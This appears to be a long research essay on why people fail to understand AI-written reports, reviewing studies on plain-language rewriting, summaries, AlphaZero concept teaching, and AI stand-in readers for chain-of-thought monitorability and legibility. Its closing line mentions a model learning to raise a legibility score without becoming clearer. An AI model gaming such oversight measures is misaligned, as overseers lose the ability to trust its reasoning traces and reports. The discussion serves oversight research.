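Legal theorists have argued that contracts need complex language to express complicated concepts without ambiguity. Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson (2022) tested this claim by experiment. According to MIT News' *Objection*, they first compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with newspapers, film scripts, academic papers and other writing to find out what was unusual about the contracts. They then gave nonlawyers either legal text or versions that changed some of these features but kept the meaning.

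The most harmful feature was center-embedding, which means putting one clause inside another. In one example from the paper, a 22-word definition separates "any payment or benefit by the Company" from "would be subject to excise tax". The reader has to remember the payment while reading what the contract will call it. In the plain version, the definition comes after the full sentence. People also understood and remembered more when common words replaced unusual ones, such as "tenant" for "lessee" and "landlord" for "lessor".

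Passive verbs and words in capitals made no difference, although both are much more common in contracts than elsewhere. Any of the features that Clark and colleagues counted in recent models' writing could likewise turn out not to affect understanding. To find out, researchers can edit one feature at a time and test readers on the result.

The researchers later gave the same tasks to more than 100 lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports how much each group could recall:

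| Readers | Legal wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlawyers | About 38% | 45% to 50% |
| Lawyers | About 45% | Over 50% |

This comes close to the four-group experiment, with legal training in place of the briefing. Rewriting contracts in plain wording raised nonlawyers' recall by 7 to 12 points. That gain was at least as large as the gap between lawyers and nonlawyers on the legal wording, which was about 7 points. Plain wording also helped the lawyers, which is hard to explain if nonlawyers struggle only because they don't know the concepts.

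Comparing lawyers with other people is an imperfect test of the effect of legal knowledge, because lawyers also read difficult documents for a living. Briefing randomly chosen nonlawyers would be a cleaner test. Even with the plain versions, people couldn't recall about half of what they had read. But legal wording affects more than memory, since in an earlier experiment, *What did I sign?*, it lowered comprehension as well as recall. People with more language experience understood more overall, but there was no sign that legal wording hurt them any less.

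A separate group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts just as enforceable as the originals, which they probably wouldn't have done if the rewriting had changed what anyone owed. A similar check for an agent's report is to ask engineers whether they would do the same thing after reading either version.

### Google's trial of AI rewriting

A company with thousands of reports can't have a person reword each one, but a model might be able to. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google with 4,563 people and 31 short texts. Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, rewrote passages from medical papers, contracts, news, literature and other sources. Each participant read texts on one subject in which they had no educational background, and answered two five-option questions about each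 text.

Among people who could see the text while answering, accuracy rose from 44.3% with the originals to 48.2% with the simplified versions, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was about the same among people who had to answer from memory.

| Subject | Gain in accuracy with simplified text |
|---|---|
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 14.6 points |
| Finance | 5.5 points |
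| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 points |
| Law | 3.5 points |
| All six subjects | 3.9 points |

*(Results from Guidroz and colleagues for readers who could see the text. The other two subjects were biology, and literature and philosophy.)*

The overall gain was only 3.9 points, so accuracy in the two remaining subjects must have fallen by about 2 points on average, given the number of people in each. The interval for medical papers runs from 8.7 to 20.6 points. If the intervals for law and aerospace are about as wide, those gains could be due to chance, although Guidroz and colleagues describe them as significant.

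The result for medical papers is much stronger, but it is based on ten questions about five texts. The three questions that improved most, by 38, 28 and 28 points, were among them. If these figures also come from people who could see the text, those three questions account for nearly two-thirds of the gain.

The rewrites explain terms as well as simplifying sentences. One passage describes a lung disease that involves "diffuse interstitial fibrosis". The simplified version calls this widespread scarring of the lung tissue, and defines emphysema as a disease that damages the air sacs. Another rewrite explains that the nucleus accumbens is a part of the brain involved in reward and motivation. The trial therefore shows that simpler wording and added explanations together help people with medical papers, but not how much of the improvement comes from the wording.

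Guidroz and colleagues did a lot to keep the content the same. They wrote the questions without seeing the rewrites, so the questions couldn't favor whatever the model had made clear. They also built an automatic check, in which a second model split the original into claims, looked for each one in the rewrite, and listed anything in the rewrite that had no source in the original. The check gave 4 penalty points for a claim that became false, 2 for a missing claim and 1 for a lost detail.

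They used this check to improve the instructions to the rewriting model over 824 rounds. The score for each set of instructions was the average readability rating, from 1 to 10, minus a tenth of the average penalty. Instructions that made the model lose one claim from every text would still have scored higher if they raised the readability rating by one point. That is a small penalty for losing a claim when one claim in a report may decide whether to switch on a script.

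Some errors got through. In the passage on lung disease, the rewrite changed "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common", but doctors can diagnose a disease more often without more people having it. The questions didn't depend on this phrase, but a summary test might have. People also did worse on some questions after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to chance or distorted information.

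Accuracy stayed below 50% even with the simplified texts. The ideas may have been too hard, but the participants were also survey takers with a reason to hurry, as Guidroz and colleagues acknowledge, and the trial did not measure how well people would answer without a text. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy here too, since it rose significantly in biology and in literature and philosophy, the two subjects in which accuracy seems to have fallen.

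### Why shortening is a different experiment

People who struggle with a long output often ask a model to summarize it. A summary changes the wording but also removes content. *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin et al., 2025) measured the effect on 195 Americans aged 18 to 22. Each person was given five passages from the ACT, a college admissions test. One passage came with no AI help, and another was replaced by a GPT-4 summary. For the other three, the help was an outline of the full text or one of two chatbots that discussed it. After each passage, participants answered the ten official questions without being able to look back.

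Etkin and colleagues grouped people by how well they did without AI. With the summary, the better readers' average fell from 82.5% to 66.5%, while the weaker readers' average rose from 44.9% to 55.4%. Summaries seem to help weak readers and harm strong ones.

Much of this pattern probably comes from how the readers were grouped. Someone who got an easy passage or guessed well in the condition without AI would land in the upper group and tend to score lower on any other passage. Someone who was unlucky would land in the lower group and tend to improve. This effect is called regression to the mean. All four tools seemed to harm the better readers and help the weaker ones, which regression to the mean would produce even if the tools did nothing.

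A second analysis avoids the problem by grouping people according to their earlier scores on college admissions tests:

| Admissions test scores | Without AI | With the AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 76.5% | 67.6% |
| Lower half | 66.2% | 61.5% |
| Never took a test | 62.1% | 56.8% |

Only the upper half's drop was statistically significant, so skilled readers understood less of the passage from a summary than from the original. But the summary no longer seems to help anyone, since average scores fell in all three groups. The upper half's drop was only about 4 points larger than the other groups'.

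Etkin and colleagues think the skilled readers did worse with GPT-4's summary because it left out much of the passage's detail, so the lost points don't show that GPT-4 wrote unclearly. With the outline, which kept the whole text and grouped it under headings, the upper half averaged 73.0%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

A rewrite used to test whether the wording or the ideas confused people has to keep every claim in the original, even if that makes it longer. A summary won't work because it leaves claims out. If people read a summary of a 40-claim report and score badly on questions about the full report, the researcher can't tell whether they misunderstood the summary or never saw the relevant claims. If the questions cover only the summary, a good score shows only that people understood an easier document.

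### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Rewriting can help only if readers could understand some version of the text. Some content might be beyond them in any wording, because it depends on ideas they don't have or on too many things at once. Chess is a good place to look for such content, since machines have played better than people for decades and often can't explain their moves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to teach grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

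The researchers looked for these ideas inside the program's neural network. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many continuations and settles on one. The researchers searched for a direction *v* in the network's internal activity that was at least as strong at every step of the chosen continuation as at the same step of the rejected ones:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every step } t$$

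Here *z*⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and *z*⁻ the activity along a rejected one. Minimizing the size of *v* keeps the idea as simple as possible. (For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.)

Before showing any candidate ideas to people, the researchers tried to teach each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those ideas didn't distinguish AlphaZero's games from human ones well enough.

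Four grandmasters took part. Each tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. They got no explanation in words. Each grandmaster saw 36 or 48 puzzles in total, which works out at 12 or 16 in each phase, so the percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards |
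|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one of the puzzles, the obvious move is to develop a bishop to a safe square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes a pawn move, and only then retreats to that square. The extra step looks pointless, but in one line the weakness it creates lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster chose the obvious move, then called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis. The same player's score on puzzles based on this idea rose from none of four to two of four.

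All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging but slight evidence. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The researchers describe no comparison group that practiced on ordinary puzzles, and they note that some puzzles may have been harder than others. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a related puzzle afterwards. Answers also counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but played another.

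The study is evidence that people can learn some of what a machine discovers. The players learned something from examples alone about moves that one of them called "not natural". But they are among the best in the world, and they still missed more than half of the final puzzles. They also saw only ideas that another network could learn. The rejected candidates may include ideas that no person could learn, or they may be mostly noise, and the study gives no way to tell.

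### Physics that nobody understands

Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and a physicist won't be satisfied with finding the right answer if they can't explain it to colleagues. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes both points from a book excerpt by the reporter Grace Huckins. In the excerpt, Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

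Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* reports that an AI model found a better design for a gravitational-wave detector and that nobody understands why it works. This may already be a case of an idea that is too hard rather than poorly worded. Physicists can presumably tell which part goes where, but they don't know why the design works, and rewording it would not reveal the reason.

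Krenn thinks tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, might break such solutions into manageable pieces. If that worked, only the first form of the solution would have been too hard for people. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI produces answers that people "can't – or don't – understand". In the first weeks after a discovery, it is easy to mistake an answer people don't yet understand for one they can't.

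### Quick to check, slower to understand

Mathematics in 2026 provides an example of how this can happen. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a rule stretches space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, two different inputs that are very close together never give the same output. The conjecture is that two different inputs then never give the same output, however far apart they are.

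In July 2026, the AI model Fable helped to find a rule for three numbers that breaks the conjecture:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check these three values by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents a computer-checked proof dated July 20, the day of the announcement.

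The result was certain almost at once, but why it was true was harder to understand. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the check "extremely quick" and says that the formula looks like "a massive miracle". More than a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel, and the formula has far fewer adjustable coefficients than that.

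Tao's post, dated July 21, reworks an earlier geometric explanation. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same output. But if the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, it is still clear after a small change which root came from which polynomial, so inputs that are close together give different outputs.

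The remaining step is to show that the possible inputs, once some are removed, are equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by calculation but does not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen instead explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formula. They leave the coefficients as an open problem, although Tao's construction produces them by calculation.

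A reader who had only the formula and three inputs that gave the same output could get full marks on a summary test. They could state the rule, say that its determinant was constant, and point out the shared output. Simpler notation or a briefing on polynomials wouldn't have helped them see why the formula had these properties, because the formula doesn't include a reason. Mathematicians had to supply new intermediate ideas, and Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. When an output lacks an explanation, the easiest remedy is to ask the model for one and test that text separately.

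The explanation took about a day to appear, but it might easily have taken years. A researcher who tested people on July 20 would have found nobody who could explain why the formula worked, and might have concluded that the idea was too hard for people.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

When readers don't understand the kinds of text people now mostly ask models to write, the evidence points more to poor wording and missing background than to ideas that are too hard. Rewriting contracts helped both lawyers and nonlawyers, and rewriting medical papers helped people with no medical education. Guo and colleagues' readers also scored higher on human-written summaries of medical abstracts than on GPT-4's. The evidence that some ideas are too hard comes mainly from research at the frontier, and consists of expert warnings and a few striking examples, with no comprehension tests.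 But none of the rewriting studies used long reports by current models on work that would take a person days, where the ideas are most likely to be the problem.

To settle the matter for current models, a researcher could add rewrites to the capability study. Specialists would produce the clearest version they could of each model's reports, with the same claims, and different readers would see the originals and the rewrites. In these invented results, the first row repeats the earlier example, and the others show two ways the rewrites might turn out:

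| Capability score | 130 | 150 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 84% | 73% | 57% |
| Rewrites, if wording is the cause | 87% | 86% | 84% |
| Rewrites, if content is the cause | 87% | 76% | 60% |

If stronger models just write worse, the rewrites should stay easy to understand and the gap between the originals and the rewrites should widen. If the ideas are harder, both versions should become harder to understand at about the same rate. Repeating the study with a briefing for readers would show whether the harder content is only unfamiliar.

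The specialists' work is also evidence. If they couldn't agree on what a report claimed, even with the finished script, the test results and plenty of time, then experts would be failing to understand it too, and testing managers on it would be pointless. If they agreed but couldn't get the managers to pass, the content would be too hard for those managers, at least in any version those specialists could write.

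One successful rewrite can prove that wording was the problem, but failed rewrites can't prove that an idea is too hard for its readers, because a better rewrite might still work. Anyone who claims that an idea is too hard should therefore report the conditions under which readers failed to understand it, such as how many writers tried to explain it, how long the readers had, and whether they could ask questions.

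Krenn's idea of manageable pieces also suggests a test. A researcher could divide a 40-claim report into eight parts of five claims and check whether people understood each part before they read the next. In the worked example, 93% of readers passed on five-claim reports. If readers pass on every part but can't answer a question that draws on several of them, the difficulty is in combining the ideas, not in any single one. A diagram of the connections might then help more than plainer sentences. If most readers fail on the same part, those five claims need a better explanation or a different reader.

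## Using AI models as stand-in readers

Testing people takes time and money, whereas an AI model can read dozens of reports in minutes. Many researchers therefore use a model as a stand-in reader to estimate how understandable a text is. (This is different from using a model to grade summaries that people have written.) They either ask the model to rate the text or test whether a weaker model can use it. Most of this research concerns reasoning traces, not the answers and reports that people usually read.

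### Asking a model to rate legibility

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides instructions that let any capable model score a reasoning trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for completeness. A trace is legible if a person can follow the text, and complete if it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A trace that applies the Pythagorean theorem in plain English gets 4 for both legibility and completeness. A full explanation in German gets 4 for completeness but 0 for legibility, because the question was in English. A single line of correct arithmetic gets 4 for legibility and 3 for completeness, because it doesn't mention the theorem.

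Emmons and colleagues scored only traces from hard problems that the model had solved. On an easy problem, a model may not need its trace to find the answer, and a failed attempt may be confusing simply because the model was confused. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater, all five models scored close to 100%:

| Model | Legibility | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
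| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

To check the rater, Emmons and colleagues damaged good traces, for example by encoding them, replacing words with nonsense or deleting important steps. The scores fell, which shows that the rater detects gibberish and large gaps. But people can also misunderstand ordinary sentences, such as "Foreign-currency invoices pass through unmatched". That sentence is grammatical and uses common words, so a rater would probably give it full marks. Emmons and colleagues did not compare the scores with how well human readers understood the traces.

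Even a trace that is easy to follow may not show which of its steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step contributed to the answer, then tested whether the important steps could be identified from the text alone. The text was a reasonably good guide to them in incorrect responses but almost no help in correct ones.

Ratings can also reflect technical faults unrelated to how a model writes. In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose used GPT-4o to rate how illegible DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces were and reported an average score of 4.3. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of Jose's code on the same 100 science questions, with a different company hosting the model. The average fell to 2.3, and the share of traces that scored 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. The model also gave fewer wrong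 answers (29%, down from 40%), which suggests that the first company had set it up badly.

Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose also mentioned feedback that the rater had scored some traces as more illegible than they were, when they were merely hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. Before rating any text, researchers should check that their copy of the model performs as well on a standard benchmark as its developer reports.

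### Testing whether a weaker model can use the text

Ratings are opinions, and people's opinions of a text are a poor guide to whether they understood it. Researchers can instead give the text to a weaker model and test whether the text helps it do better on a task. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) did this with 84,396 reasoning traces in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. The traces came from 12 open models that each answered 5,000 competition math problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic questions from the law school admissions test.

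For each trace that led to a correct answer, they followed these steps:

1. Split the trace into sentences.
2. Give a weak model the question and the first three sentences of the trace, presented as if the weak model had written them, and let it continue to an answer.
3. Do the same with the first six sentences, the first nine, and so on to the end.
4. Record whether the weak model was right each time, and how far through the trace it had got as a percentage.

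The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. Together they made about 6.4 million attempts, far more than researchers could collect from people.

If *μ*(*x*) is the weak models' average accuracy after they have received *x*% of a model's traces, first-order transfer utility is the average of *μ* over all the percentages tested:

$$\text{FOTU} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

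Here *X* is the set of percentages, which go up in steps of 2. Suppose researchers test only four points. With one model's traces, the weak models get 30%, 40%, 60% and 90% of answers right after a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the trace. With a second model's traces, they get 10%, 10%, 10% and 90%. The complete traces are equally useful, but the first model scores 0.55 and the second only 0.30, because the second model's traces didn't help the weak models until the last quarter.

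| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility rank | Rank without answers (math, science, logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 12, 12, 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 11, 10, 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 6, 9, 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 3, 2, 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 7, 8, 12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 5, 7, 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 10, 5, 11 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
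| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 4, 3, 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 8, 11, 7 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 9, 6, 5 |

*(Results from Roytburg and colleagues. The last column leaves out every partial trace that already contained the answer.)*

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last on transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B ranked eighth on accuracy and second on transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that current training produces traces that work for strong models but are opaque to weaker ones.

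The table contains clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third on accuracy and first on transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth on accuracy and third on transfer utility. Magistral-Small, with middling accuracy, came last on transfer utility. Kimi ranked first partly because some of its partial traces already contained the answer, which a weak model could copy. When Roytburg and colleagues removed those traces, Kimi dropped to sixth in math, ninth in science and fourth in logic. DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three in all three subjects, so it is the better example of a model that is both accurate and easy for weak models to follow.

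The correlation of −0.39 is also weaker evidence than it looks. It pools 36 results, one for each of 12 models on each of the three sets of questions. By Roytburg and colleagues' counts, the models solved about 83% of the math problems and 50% of the science questions, but average transfer utility was lower in math (0.45) than in science (0.55). Part of the negative correlation therefore comes from differences between math and science rather than between strong and weak models. The overall ranks in the table give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with 12 models. The published 95% interval, −0.42 to −0.36, is narrow because it reflects only which traces were sampled, and a different set of 12 models might give quite a different figure.

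Transfer utility correlated much more strongly with length (0.68). OpenReasoning-32B's traces averaged 5,716 tokens, and Gemma-3-12B's averaged 686. It makes sense that a small model benefits from having every step written out, but a person might stop reading long before the end.

The ranking does not depend much on which weak model is used as the reader. Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B produced nearly the same ranking of the 12 models, with an average correlation of 0.90. Llama-3.3-70B, a far stronger reader, also agreed closely with Phi-3-Mini on a sample of 151 math problems. However, all of these AI readers could still differ from people in the same way.

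In a further test, weak models judged whether complete traces were correct. In math, Phi-3-Mini judged more accurately when the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. In science, that advantage disappeared after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. Phi-3-Mini's judgments of science traces were only slightly better than guessing, probably because it lacked the necessary facts. A stand-in reader can't show which explanations are clearer if it knows too little about the subject.

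### Summaries for a weaker model

Instead of reasoning traces, an experiment from July 2026 used text written to inform a reader. To explore whether people could oversee large amounts of AI research by reading summaries, it used 48 invented languages as a toy version of the problem. Three Claude models each studied 100 translated phrases from a language, worked out its grammar and wrote a short summary of the rules. A weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then used the summary and a glossary to translate 40 new phrases.

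| What Gemma received with the glossary | Phrases translated correctly |
|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8's summary (150 tokens) | 43% |
| Both | 50% |

A summary of about 100 words helped Gemma as much as all the examples it came from, and more than the complete rulebook the researchers had used to create the language. Gemma still did better with the summary when the researchers cut the rulebook down to the rules Opus had included, so the advantage came from how Opus phrased them.

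Skill at the task did not guarantee a useful summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of phrases correctly, close to Opus's 99%, but its best summary helped only about as much as 15 examples. Sonnet may have explained the rules poorly, but its summaries also stated fewer of them correctly, and one published example got the word order wrong. Gemma could have understood that summary perfectly and still mistranslated every phrase. A test of usefulness measures understanding only if the text is correct, which is why Roytburg and colleagues' main analysis used only traces that led to the right answer.

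The best summary length depended on the reader's task. When Gemma translated, Opus's summaries worked best at 150 tokens, and longer ones lowered accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. When Gemma only had to judge whether a given translation was correct, accuracy rose with summary length up to about 300 tokens and then stayed level. A still weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not use any of the summaries to translate, but one of them raised its accuracy at judging translations from 51% to 64%. The same summary could therefore look useless or helpful depending on the stand-in and the task.

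### Does what helps a weak model help a person?

All these methods assume that text that is easier for a weak model is also easier for people. The most direct evidence for this is now more than two years old and comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained a large model from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a small model could check. The large model earned rewards for convincing the small one, with correct solutions in one role and wrong solutions in the other. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

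The researchers also asked people to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each. When they trained the large model only to get the right answer, people judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. Later in that training, many of the solutions became almost unintelligible. Training against the small model avoided this. By the end, people could judge the large model's solutions as well as they could before any training, even though it solved many more problems.

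The benefit appeared when the small model had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the large model's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, or when the two models were the same size, the solutions were hard to follow, although Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. The people in the study checked solutions but did not explain them.

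Later research concentrated on the method's main drawback, that the more legible model solved fewer problems (about 60%, compared with 80% for one trained only on correctness). *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution, without changing the answer, so that a small model can check it. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 method. The rewrites also became shorter and better organized. But neither Kim and Lee nor Roytburg and colleagues tested people, so the evidence that the benefit carries over to human readers still comes mainly from grade-school math and models that are now long out of date.

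There is also evidence against the assumption. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text about events that overlap in time. Three of the four learned most from DeepSeek-R1's original traces. One hundred people on Prolific, 25 for each kind of text, then rated five examples:

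| Kind of text | "I could follow each step" (1 to 5) | Mental demand (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini's explanations of those traces | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps generated by a simple program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

*(Median ratings from Bhambri and colleagues.)*

People rated the text that worked best for training small models as the hardest to follow. They liked the program's steps best, which were among the worst for training. However, learning from thousands of traces during training is different from using one trace to answer a question, so the result doesn't directly contradict the research on transfer utility. Bhambri and colleagues also collected ratings without testing comprehension, so we don't know which version people understood best.

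Different methods gave very different results for DeepSeek-R1. An AI rater judged its traces to be 99% legible, and R1 ranked third of 12 on transfer utility, but people rated its traces the least understandable of four kinds of text. These results don't strictly conflict, since the studies used different questions and compared R1's traces with different alternatives. Still, a researcher who used only one of the methods could reach a very different conclusion about how readable R1 is, depending on which one they chose.

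A more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for a human reader, according to research on reading speed. Because people read predictable words faster, researchers can use a language model's predictions to estimate how long readers will spend on each word. Clark and colleagues cite studies in which larger language models often matched human reading times less well than smaller ones. Models with artificially limited memory matched them better. The likely reason is that large models are trained on far more text than anyone could read and can still use details from ten pages earlier in a document. They can therefore predict words that a person would stumble over.

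Reading speed is not the same as comprehension. A very small model such as Phi-3-Mini may also fail on a report because of an arithmetic error that no accountant would make, yet correctly interpret technical terms that the accountant has never seen. Experiments are therefore needed to find the right size for a stand-in.

### Checking a stand-in against people

The most direct check is to compare people and models on the same outputs. The researcher takes a sample of outputs that people have already summarized and gives each candidate stand-in the same background information, summary task and new-case questions that the people had. Graders then mark all the summaries by the same rules, without knowing which ones a model wrote. The stand-in should write several summaries of each output so that the researcher can calculate how often it passes. The researcher should also test the stand-in without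 the output, to measure how well it does on its own. Phi-3-Mini, for example, solved 21% of the math problems without any help.

The researcher first compares rankings, ordering the reports by the share of people who passed and again by the share of the stand-in's summaries that passed, then calculating the rank correlation. The researcher should do this separately at each level of complexity. Otherwise, a stand-in could score well just because both it and people do worse on longer reports, and a word count might score equally well. It also helps to split the human readers into two random halves and correlate their rankings. If the halves correlate at only 0.7, it would be unreasonable to reject a stand-in for falling short of 0.9.

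Thirty reports would give only a rough estimate of the correlation. A measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. With 100 reports, the range would narrow to about 0.46 to 0.71.

A stand-in can rank reports perfectly and still be badly wrong about where people stop understanding them. In this invented example, the human results are those from the earlier calculation of breakdown points:

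| Claims in the report | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who pass | 93% | 85% | 62% | 30% | 12% | 25 claims |
| Stand-in summaries that pass | 98% | 95% | 88% | 71% | 45% | 73 claims |

Both rows fall at every step, so the rankings are identical. But a company that relied on the stand-in would let its agents write reports about three times the length that half of its managers could understand. The researcher could correct for this by dividing the stand-in's breakdown point by three, if the ratio stays the same.

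That ratio may change with the next generation of models. Suppose a new model uses denser wording, which slows people down but doesn't affect the stand-in. The stand-in's breakdown point stays at 73 claims, so the corrected estimate for people is still about 25, but the true figure has fallen to 15. The researcher would only find this out by testing people on the new model's reports.

The individual mistakes are also worth comparing. If most managers wrongly think that the foreign-currency invoices passed and the stand-in never makes that mistake, the stand-in won't help anyone find the sentence that needs rewriting, however well its overall scores match. A stand-in that makes the same mistake is more useful, because a developer could run it on every draft and send only the doubtful ones to people.

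When a new generation of models comes out, the researcher should repeat the comparison with a fresh sample of its outputs and keep the stand-in unchanged. If the stand-in changed too, a shift in the scores could come from either model. Open-weight models are convenient because anyone can save a copy. When the stand-in needs replacing, the researcher should run both the old and new versions on the earlier outputs, for which human results already exist.

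A new test with human readers is also necessary if a developer has trained a model to score well with the stand-in. Emmons and colleagues advise against using their legibility scores as a training target, because a model might learn to raise the score without becoming easier to understand.
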